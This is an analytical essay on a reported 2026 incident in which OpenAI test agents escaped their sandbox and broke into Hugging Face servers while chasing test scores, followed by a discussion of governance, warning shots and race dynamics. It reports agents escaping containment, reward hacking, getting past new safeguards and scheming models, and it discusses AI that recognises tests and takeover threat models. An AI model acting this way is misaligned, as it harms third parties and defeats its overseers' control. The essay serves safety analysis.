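### Ten weeks at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks without supervision. They got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find answers to the test. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, though no person had told them to.

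The timeline below comes mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) and Sabin's account of the longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI could see | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed | The leaders who handled the July problems did not know how significant this was |
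| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to the agents | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by the agents made an internal service fail | The security team closed one known route, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems | OpenAI had not yet connected this with its own models |
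| 19–21 July | Another alert led to an investigation | OpenAI began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and made its role public |

People at OpenAI failed to act on these signs for different reasons. In late May the information did not reach everyone who needed it, as in Barry Turner's account of how disasters build up. On 27 June the staff on duty knew about the activity but misjudged it. In early July the security team did act. Like the repairs to the shuttle's seals, its fix dealt with the fault that had just appeared and allowed work to resume before anyone understood why the agents were behaving this way, and by 8 July they were back on the internet.

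A team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the internet, but that doesn't mean the people in charge of security knew. Newspapers tend to report simply that OpenAI knew, as The Next Web does in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The distinction does not excuse the company, because part of a safety system's purpose is to pass such information on.

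OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the signals could have led it to respond earlier. Hindsight matters for the June alert, because the published accounts don't include how many harmless alerts the same tool raised. It matters much less for the May observation. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, so an agent on the internet was a clear containment failure, whatever happened afterwards. Stopping the test would have delayed OpenAI somewhat, while most of the risk of continuing fell on companies that did not know about the test.

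The tendency behind the intrusion, which researchers call reward hacking, was also well known. OpenAI's report cites a decade-old experiment in which an AI playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the 2026 test, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Training had also sometimes rewarded models for cheating. The agents' behaviour closely matches Wiener's warning about a machine that pursues the purpose people put into it instead of the one they meant. It is much weaker evidence for the warning about extinction, which would also require far more capable AI.

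### What employees had told their managers

On 29 September *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had warned senior executives months before the intrusion. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries the start of the report. In emails the reporters saw, the employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no further safeguards.

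OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026). He added that OpenAI was improving its practices as its models became more capable, but that it had to move faster.

If the emails are as described, the executives had heard the warning and ranked it below the release date. The report relies on two unnamed people and messages that readers can't see in full, and nobody has said how many other concerns the same executives heard that spring. The employees also asked for better monitoring, but monitoring alone would not have been enough, since people had noticed the agents' behaviour in both May and June and the tests continued.

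OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave another explanation, that the company had underestimated its models' hacking abilities (The Next Web, *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*). That would be a failure of belief, but OpenAI must have known of some risk, because it had started limiting those abilities to vetted users earlier that year. The two explanations are compatible, because executives who think a model is fairly harmless will see less reason to delay its release.

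Other employees had been complaining for years, though not always about the same thing.

- **Theft of secrets.** Hackers got into OpenAI's systems in 2023, and the programme manager Leopold Aschenbrenner then sent the board a memo saying that the company was doing too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its work. It fired him in 2024. OpenAI says that the memo was not the reason, according to Fortune (2024).
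- **Priorities.** Jan Leike, who helped lead a team working on the control of future AI, left in 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products", as Fortune (2025) recounts.
- **Freedom to speak.** In June 2024 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. Several OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, NZ Herald reported.

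Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT. Some believed that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) carries the report and OpenAI's response that it invests heavily in security and is one of the world's most targeted organisations. These warnings were about outsiders gaining access. They make it more believable that managers gave security a low priority, but they did not predict that the company's own agents would get out. Treating them as predictions would make the intrusion look more foreseeable than it was.

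Whether employees can safely speak up is still disputed. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three employees OpenAI fired around the start of October 2026 said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information.

### Was the disclosure an advertisement?

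Some people treated even OpenAI's announcement of the intrusion as marketing. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied.

OpenAI seems to have been reluctant to release bad news about its agents rather than eager to advertise their dangerous abilities. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, although employees had known for weeks. OpenAI also announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion only after the victim had gone public. It may well have used the news to its advantage once it had to release it.

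The wiki incident also matters as a warning. An OpenAI spokesperson called the Hugging Face intrusion "unprecedented" three days after announcing it, according to Fortune (2026). Its severity may have been unprecedented, but Nolan describes the events at the wiki as closely parallel to the intrusion.

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during tests. *The New York Times* also listed Google.

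### What governments and companies did

The record is more complicated than Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, suggests. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), he summed up the Times report as a greedy company causing chaos while the "government does nothing to stop them". The table treats the July 2026 intrusion as the harm and sorts the main responses by whether they came before or after it. "No binding action" means that nobody had to do anything as a result.

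| Date | Response | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders AI companies to share safety test results; President Trump revokes the order in January 2025 | Action before harm, later undone |
| 2024 | The European Union (EU) adopts the AI Act | Action before harm |
| September 2025 | California passes SB 53, in force from January 2026 | Action before harm |
| December 2025 | New York passes the RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Action before harm |
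| June 2026 | Trump's executive order invites companies to let the government test models before release | No binding action |
| June 2026 | The US government puts export controls on two Anthropic models for about two weeks | Action before harm |
| By late August 2026 | Fifteen states tell OpenAI to keep its documents, and Alabama sends a subpoena | Action after harm |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and delays its Astra model | Action after harm, by choice |
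| August and September 2026 | Members of Congress send OpenAI critical letters | No binding action |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | Action after harm, by choice |
| 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call | No binding action |
| 23 November 2026 | The UN Secretary-General calls for a global framework within a year | No binding action |
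| December 2026 | The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic | Action after harm, not yet begun |

Europe, California and New York all passed binding laws in response to warnings, before the intrusion occurred. This is the opposite of what the hot stove comparison predicts. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) explains that California requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

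But these laws mostly require companies to plan, disclose and report. They appear to contain nothing that would have made OpenAI stop its test on 27 June. A stronger Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to take safety measures before training a very large model, including making sure they could shut it down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought rules based on a model's size could give people a false sense of security.

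Most of the rules also apply too late, because they concern models that companies release. Lawmakers had heeded a warning about dangerous products, but the agent responsible for most of the intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI never put on the market. The Next Web points out that the EU's duties to report serious incidents and secure a model apply only once it is on the market. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation has this gap. California's law is a partial exception, because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

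### Acting on a demonstration

The American government changed course before the intrusion. The Trump administration took office wanting to remove AI rules, and its advisers doubted most warnings. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and Kahn and Forlini describe a marked shift in policy afterwards. The administration issued the executive order in early June, asking companies to provide new models up to 30 days before release but stating explicitly that the order did not create a licensing system.

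The government then went further than its own order. After Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos, officials imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone, including its own staff. They also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the intrusion. It became widely available only on 9 July. By then the agents were already back on the internet, so controlling the public release did not help.

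Officials were responding to what they had seen a model do, rather than to an argument or an injury. The stove comparison leaves out this possibility, although a child can feel a stove's heat before touching it. Their response suggests that a demonstration may persuade officials who have dismissed years of written warnings. But the concerns about Mythos involved national security and banking, which powerful agencies already oversaw. A demonstration of a less familiar danger might not have persuaded officials so quickly.

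### What changed after July

Lawmakers have so far responded to harm more with letters than with laws. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI in August, and on 2 September Representative Casar's office (2026) called the company's answer insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) objected in a letter that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra six days earlier while describing the model as "less monitorable". Senator Bernie Sanders also threatened action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). Alabama's subpoena can compel OpenAI to hand over documents, but it doesn't change how anyone tests a model.

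International responses have been weaker still. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the Paris Call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits. Neither the United States nor China signed. Al Jazeera reported in November that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for independent oversight of AI, but he cannot impose it. The European investigations could lead to fines. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that they might open that month, although some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests.

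It may be too early to judge. About five months have passed since OpenAI's disclosure. Chernobyl led to two treaties within five months, but American drug law took about eight months to change after the first elixir deaths.

OpenAI fits the stove comparison much better than governments do. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August the company paused some of its frontier training (the training of its most capable models) and moved resources to safety. In September, a research model again got limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and frontier training now runs without a live internet connection.

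In May, agents reached the internet without permission, but the tests continued for weeks. An intrusion then embarrassed OpenAI worldwide. When a similar warning sign appeared in September, the company stopped its most important work. This is probably the clearest evidence in the history of AI that harm changed behaviour where a warning had not.

The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because by September the models were more capable, and prosecutors and journalists were watching. OpenAI had also learned only part of the lesson. 凤凰网 reports that the September model got past safeguards that OpenAI had only just introduced, and that a review then found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. But OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns, so this time a warning from staff had an effect. It is less clear whether the company reorganised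 sensibly. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denies.

### Was the public waiting for harm?

Polls suggest that ordinary Americans had not ignored the warnings. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was still 50 per cent in 2025. Concern rose as ChatGPT made AI familiar, years before any AI agent broke into a company.

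Concern was high after the intrusion too. In the AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These polls asked different questions from Pew's, so they can't show how much the intrusion added to concern.

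People can also worry about AI without wanting a particular law or voting for the politician who passes it. They can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still use a chatbot. But half the public was already more worried than excited about AI in 2025, when the federal government was removing rules on it. The experts who expected that only a disaster could create enough public pressure therefore seem to have been at least partly wrong about what was missing.

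## Can advanced AI be governed by learning from accidents?

OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and OpenAI stopped its most important training in September when a model again got onto the internet. If AI failures stay about this size, companies and governments could make AI safer the way engineers made aircraft safer, by investigating each accident and fixing its cause. That will not work if a failure leaves nobody able to fix anything.

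### The case for fixing problems as they appear

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for learning from failures. They expect organisations to try an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would then shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run something important.

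Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from failures that nobody can predict. Better computer security, for example, helps against both a criminal using AI and an AI acting on its own. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn against the "false comfort of prediction" and against trying to prevent all harm. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues for resilience, because damaging AI incidents may become a lasting part of life.

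Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can make companies careless, as it did with steamboats and meatpacking. Those races ended when regulation made companies bear the costs of poor safety. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. This is encouraging, but people can usually tell which company's car crashed. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, harm from social media is much harder to trace, and regulators there have been slow.

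The July intrusion supports some of this. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruder with the help of AI, according to Darden School of Business' *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), and Scientific American reported that the disclosed damage was limited. But Narayanan and Kapoor had also discussed the boat-racing AI that circled for points, and predicted that agents built this way would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. OpenAI's agents similarly pursued a test score, and they were effective enough to break into a real company. They did so during testing, before anyone had promoted them through a series of minor tasks.

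### A failure nobody can correct

Eliezer Yudkowsky begins his argument against relying on accidents with engineering projects that nobody can repair once they are under way. No technician could reach NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars, but its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna at Earth, so the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

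Yudkowsky thinks learning from accidents would fail with an AI much more capable than people, because it could stop anyone from correcting it. He accepts that researchers can learn from weaker AI, but he argues that any experiment safe enough to repeat uses an AI that could not take over, so its behavior gives little evidence of what an AI that could take over would do.

Clean test results are much weaker evidence that an AI is trustworthy if it can tell when it is being tested. Suppose, for illustration, that one AI in five is untrustworthy and that trustworthy ones never misbehave in tests. If an untrustworthy AI misbehaves in 1 test in 10, fifty clean tests reduce the chance that an AI is untrustworthy from 20 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If it recognises most tests and behaves well in them, so that it misbehaves in only 1 in 1,000, fifty clean tests reduce the chance only to about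 19 per cent.

Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) makes the argument more precise by focusing on the first moment when an AI could disempower or kill everyone if it tried. From then on, people can no longer rely on the AI being too weak and are safe only if it chooses not to try.

How worrying an irreversible bet is depends on how likely it is to fail. Anyone who drinks from a bottle of water is betting irreversibly that it contains no poison, but this is rarely a serious worry because poison is so unlikely. Carlsmith also notes that people sometimes get difficult things, such as the moon landing, right the first time by practising in less dangerous conditions that are similar enough. They could also learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe, for instance by catching an AI in a failed takeover attempt.

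A single AI may never be in a position to take over, and Carlsmith thinks we should try to ensure this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist. But if people rely on other AIs for that strength, those AIs might be able to take over together. Several AIs could also seize power at about the same time without coordinating, perhaps during a war. He considers both harder to rule out than a takeover by a single AI. If the uncoordinated attempts came months apart, people would have more time to notice and correct each one.

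Critics of Yudkowsky reply that a country at war also gets only one chance, yet one side often wins. An AI attempting a takeover may have only one chance as well. This is a fair point about a single attempt, but defeating one AI would not stop people from building another. If each of fifty generations of AI carried a 1 per cent risk of an irreversible failure, humanity would have about a 61 per cent chance of getting through all fifty without one.

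### Where the two sides differ

The disagreement is partly about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be no more capable, in ways that matter for control, than people who use AI themselves. They predicted, for example, that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. People often give to charity willingly, so this does not quite refute the prediction, but it makes it harder to assume that AI's abilities will stay comfortably limited.

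Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether anyone can work out why an AI failed. When a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a rehearsal in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and saw why the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies cannot do this. They say that when an AI misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that deception is an engineering problem, and that developers can examine an AI's internal workings and use other AIs to detect deceit.

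OpenAI's investigation of the July intrusion falls between these positions. It identified the routes the agents took and found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, which is more than retraining blindly. Then in September, another model got past safeguards the company had just introduced.

Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, with disastrous results. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. They reject using estimates of its probability to weigh costs and benefits because the estimates vary so widely. They are right that the estimates are weak, but a government that does nothing is still acting on an assumption about how likely the harm is.

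Governments cannot simply prepare for both possibilities. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour making powerful AI widely available because this helps defenders and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. They concede that it could also make a superintelligent AI harder to control. If Yudkowsky is right, some of the measures they recommend for resilience would increase the danger.

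### Would people recognise a warning shot?

Many people who doubt that gradual learning will be enough still hope for a warning shot that changes minds in time. Researchers who want to halt the development of more powerful AI have proposed eight conditions for a warning shot to work. The table applies them to the July intrusion.

| Condition | What it requires | The July 2026 intrusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
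| Likely | The event actually happens | Met |
| Timely | It leaves time to prevent something worse | Probably met |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Weak: nobody was hurt and no service people rely on stopped |
| Sudden | It happens in a short, recognisable moment | Mostly met: both companies went public within a week, though the agents had been active for longer |
| Unexpected | People see something they had thought implausible | Met for people who had called the danger hypothetical, but not for those who had predicted it |
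| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Strongly met |
| Backlash | People want less AI development, not more | Mixed |
| Response ready | A workable policy already has supporters | Partly met |

Attribution was the criterion the intrusion met best. In the earlier attacks using Claude, a hacker had chosen the targets, so people could blame the hacker. This time, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the intrusion. But it also said they were "operating under reduced safeguards" in an internal test, which lets people blame the test and feel safe about the products they use.

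The incident's effects were hard to see, but its story was easy to grasp. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that similar dangers were already public, and suggests this incident got through to officials because it sounded like science fiction coming true. Graphs of AI's growing abilities had impressed them less. A good story may therefore partly make up for a lack of visible damage.

The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Congressman Gottheimer cited the incidents as a reason for mandatory rules. A bipartisan group had already drafted the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following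 OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. The Act would make developers of leading models disclose risks, which is a much smaller step than limiting what companies may build.

Others took the intrusion as a reason to build more AI. Hugging Face had been unable to use the best American models to defend itself, and had used Chinese ones instead. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open AI tools for defence, according to Platformer, which regards the alliance mostly as lobbying. An article in Lawfare argues that OpenAI used the crisis to its advantage, because warning people that its AI is dangerous also advertises how powerful the AI is.

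Whether this counts as failure depends on what people were supposed to learn. Under the eight conditions, better defences count as a distraction from stopping more dangerous AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor would probably call them the right response. The conditions are also easier to apply after an event than before it, and nobody has tested them on a fair sample of past disasters, so counting how many the intrusion met would mean little.

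A much worse disaster might not settle the argument either. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the coronavirus pandemic. Scientists still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but one might have expected even the possibility to end research that makes viruses more dangerous. By August 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such research, but countries had done little to jointly restrict it. If a terrorist used AI to make a disease, AI companies could argue that the world needed better AI to fight diseases.

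### Acting without a disaster

Some people who worry about AI think that growing concern can make society act without an accident to warn it first. They suggest that people may have done little so far because they were not paying attention. They also argue that AI differs from the dangers that governments have usually neglected. A minister who delayed a ban on asbestos was in no danger from the delay, but an AI that escaped human control could kill ministers too. On this view, leaders who understand the danger will treat it like the threat of war.

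Nuclear weapons are the main precedent for this argument, because governments grasped how destructive they would be before anyone exploded one. But the first governments to understand this hurried to build them. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on how to do it. Leaders who fear AI may conclude that it would be worse for a rival to have it first.

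### When a greater danger does not slow the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that a warning shot alone would not slow a race to build AI as capable as people at every mental task. Two rivals each decide whether to deploy such an AI first. Let V be the prize for the winner, I the cost of deploying, p the chance that the AI is safe, and D the loss that each rival suffers if it is not. If the loser of the race gets nothing, the average results for one rival are:

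- Deploy first: pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Let the other deploy first: −(1 − p)D

Deploying first is therefore better by pV − I. The catastrophe, D, does not appear in this difference because it would hurt both rivals whoever caused it. The advantage of going first stays the same even if a warning shot convinces them that the catastrophe would be twice as bad.

If V is 30, I is 10, p is 80 per cent and D is 100, a rival who deploys first expects to lose 6, but one who lets the other go first expects to lose 20. Each therefore has a reason to deploy an AI that it expects to do more harm than good. Tan calls the range of cases where this happens the "suicide region".

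A warning shot can even speed up the race if each rival thinks its own AI would be safer, and the companies that most fear a catastrophe may then hurry the most. If a company believes its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 70 per cent, the advantage of going first rises from 14 to 24. Doubling D, the harm from a catastrophe, raises it to 34.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on the strong assumption that if one rival waits, the other will certainly deploy. The next table adds the possibility that both wait, which gives each of them 0. It also lets a warning shot change p. This seems realistic, since an AI that breaks out of a test is evidence that AI is less safe than people thought.

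| Situation | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Best choice if the rival will deploy | Best choice if the rival will hold back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss from a catastrophe is 50 | 4 | −10 | Deploy | Deploy |
| Loss is 100 | −6 | −20 | Deploy | Hold back |
| Loss is 100, chance of safety only 30% | −71 | −70 | Hold back | Hold back |
| Loss is 100, and whoever deploys an unsafe AI pays a further 100 | −26 | −20 | Hold back | Hold back |
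| Loss is 100, and the loser of the race gets 40% of the prize | −15.6 | −10.4 | Hold back | Hold back |

In the first row, each rival does better by deploying, whatever the other does, like the two states that shared a river. In the second row, which is in Tan's suicide region, each would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too. A warning shot that moves rivals from the first row to the second makes an agreement to stop much easier to keep, though it does not end the race. Tan cites a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that reaches a similar result, but thinks the model applies only before a race has begun.

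The last two rows show Tan's own remedies. The penalty would have to be money that a developer deposits in advance and forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, because nobody could collect it after a catastrophe. The deposit would have to equal twice each rival's loss to remove the whole suicide region. Tan admits nobody could afford that, though a smaller deposit would still help. Sharing the prize makes losing less frightening. Inspections would also help while both rivals are far from success, but near the end they might make one rival rush by revealing that the other was about to win.

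People in the industry describe their position similarly. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the signatories thought no company could realistically slow down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once people take the stakes seriously (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

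These appeals are easy to make and hard to test. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that a careful company that stopped alone would lose its influence and achieve little, and that companies should instead publicly promise to slow down if all their competitors do. Such promises would at least show which companies wanted an agreement. OpenAI paused on its own in August and September, contrary to a strict reading of Tan's model. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI may not have thought that a rival was close to winning.

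### How much evidence is enough?

Governments face what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act on limited evidence, their rules may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may arrive too late to prevent the harm. The report adds that governments can ease the dilemma by deciding in advance how they will respond to new evidence, or by requiring developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

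Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments systematically neglect some risks when they demand too much evidence before regulating. Companies control most of the information about their own models and can benefit when regulators lack it. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. The paper mainly proposes that governments first adopt rules that produce evidence, and it lists 15 aims for such rules.

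In the same year, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, including Narayanan, argued in *Science* that AI policy should be based on evidence. They recommended testing before release, more openness from companies, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. All of these measures would also produce evidence, so the two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest.

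The remaining dispute is about what to do before the evidence is available. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose requiring a licence to build certain AI models, partly because they think a state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Casper and his colleagues worry more that a lack of evidence will become an excuse for inaction. The history of leaded petrol supports their worry and suggests that rules that produce evidence should also set a deadline for acting on it.

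Even good evidence from accidents could mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, reflects what journalists find interesting because its cases come from news reports. It also cannot include a kind of disaster that has never happened, and that absence is weak evidence about what a future AI more capable than any in the database could do.

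### Means of acting before harm

Some AI companies have made **commitments triggered by test results**, stating in advance what they will do if a model shows a dangerous ability. Anthropic published the first well-known policy of this kind in 2023. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set limits on severe risks and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep within those limits. These policies have had some effect. In May 2025, before anyone had been hurt, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because, after testing, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

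The weakness of these safety policies is that each company writes its own, judges its own results and can change the rules. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the competitor, but one careless company could still lower the standard for others. The policies have also focused on protecting the public from released models, whereas the July intrusion came from testing.

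Incident reporting has so far been mostly voluntary. Fortune (2026) points out that the public knows about the July intrusion only because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose it, and that no frontier AI policy then in force would have required them to tell even a government. California's law requires reports of serious incidents, but it covers loss of control over a model only if somebody is killed or injured, and deception by a model only in narrow circumstances. A near miss, which is the least harmful kind of accident to learn from, can therefore go unreported.

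Disclosure seems to have helped. Anthropic and Meta reported break-ins by their own models soon after OpenAI's announcement, perhaps because they had heard what to look for. If OpenAI had reported the earlier takeover of a German wiki site promptly, other companies might have started looking sooner. The airlines' confidential reporting system would be a reasonable model, but there are far fewer AI companies than pilots, so a report might reveal its sender even with the names removed.

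**Outside audits** let people who do not work for a company check its claims. Since 2023, companies have invited independent groups and government institutes to test some models before release. One group, Apollo Research, advised Anthropic in 2025 not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic changed the model before releasing it. These audits are still mostly voluntary, so a company can choose what the auditors see and how long they have. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers, but only from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A clean audit will also be less reassuring if the model can recognise tests.

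**Whistleblower protection** makes it safer for employees to report a danger. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. California now forbids large AI developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger, and requires these companies to provide an anonymous way to report one. Such protection should help warnings reach someone, but it does not oblige anyone to act on them. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring before the July intrusion reached senior executives, who reportedly put the release date first.

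**Escalation thresholds** address this last problem. They specify which events must stop the work or be reported to a named senior person, so tired staff on duty do not have to decide whether an event is serious enough. Engineers already use circuit breakers that stop a machine when it passes a set limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest the same for AI. If OpenAI had required every test to stop when an agent reached the internet without permission, it would have stopped in late May. OpenAI did decide to stop in September, which suggests such a rule is practical.

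Some of these stops would be unnecessary, but the rule could still be worthwhile if an intrusion does far more harm than a pause. After many false alarms, a manager with a release date to meet will want to make an exception. NASA's booster manager made such exceptions when he repeatedly waived the launch constraint on the shuttle's seals. A company could guard against this by requiring somebody outside the project to agree before anyone waives the rule.
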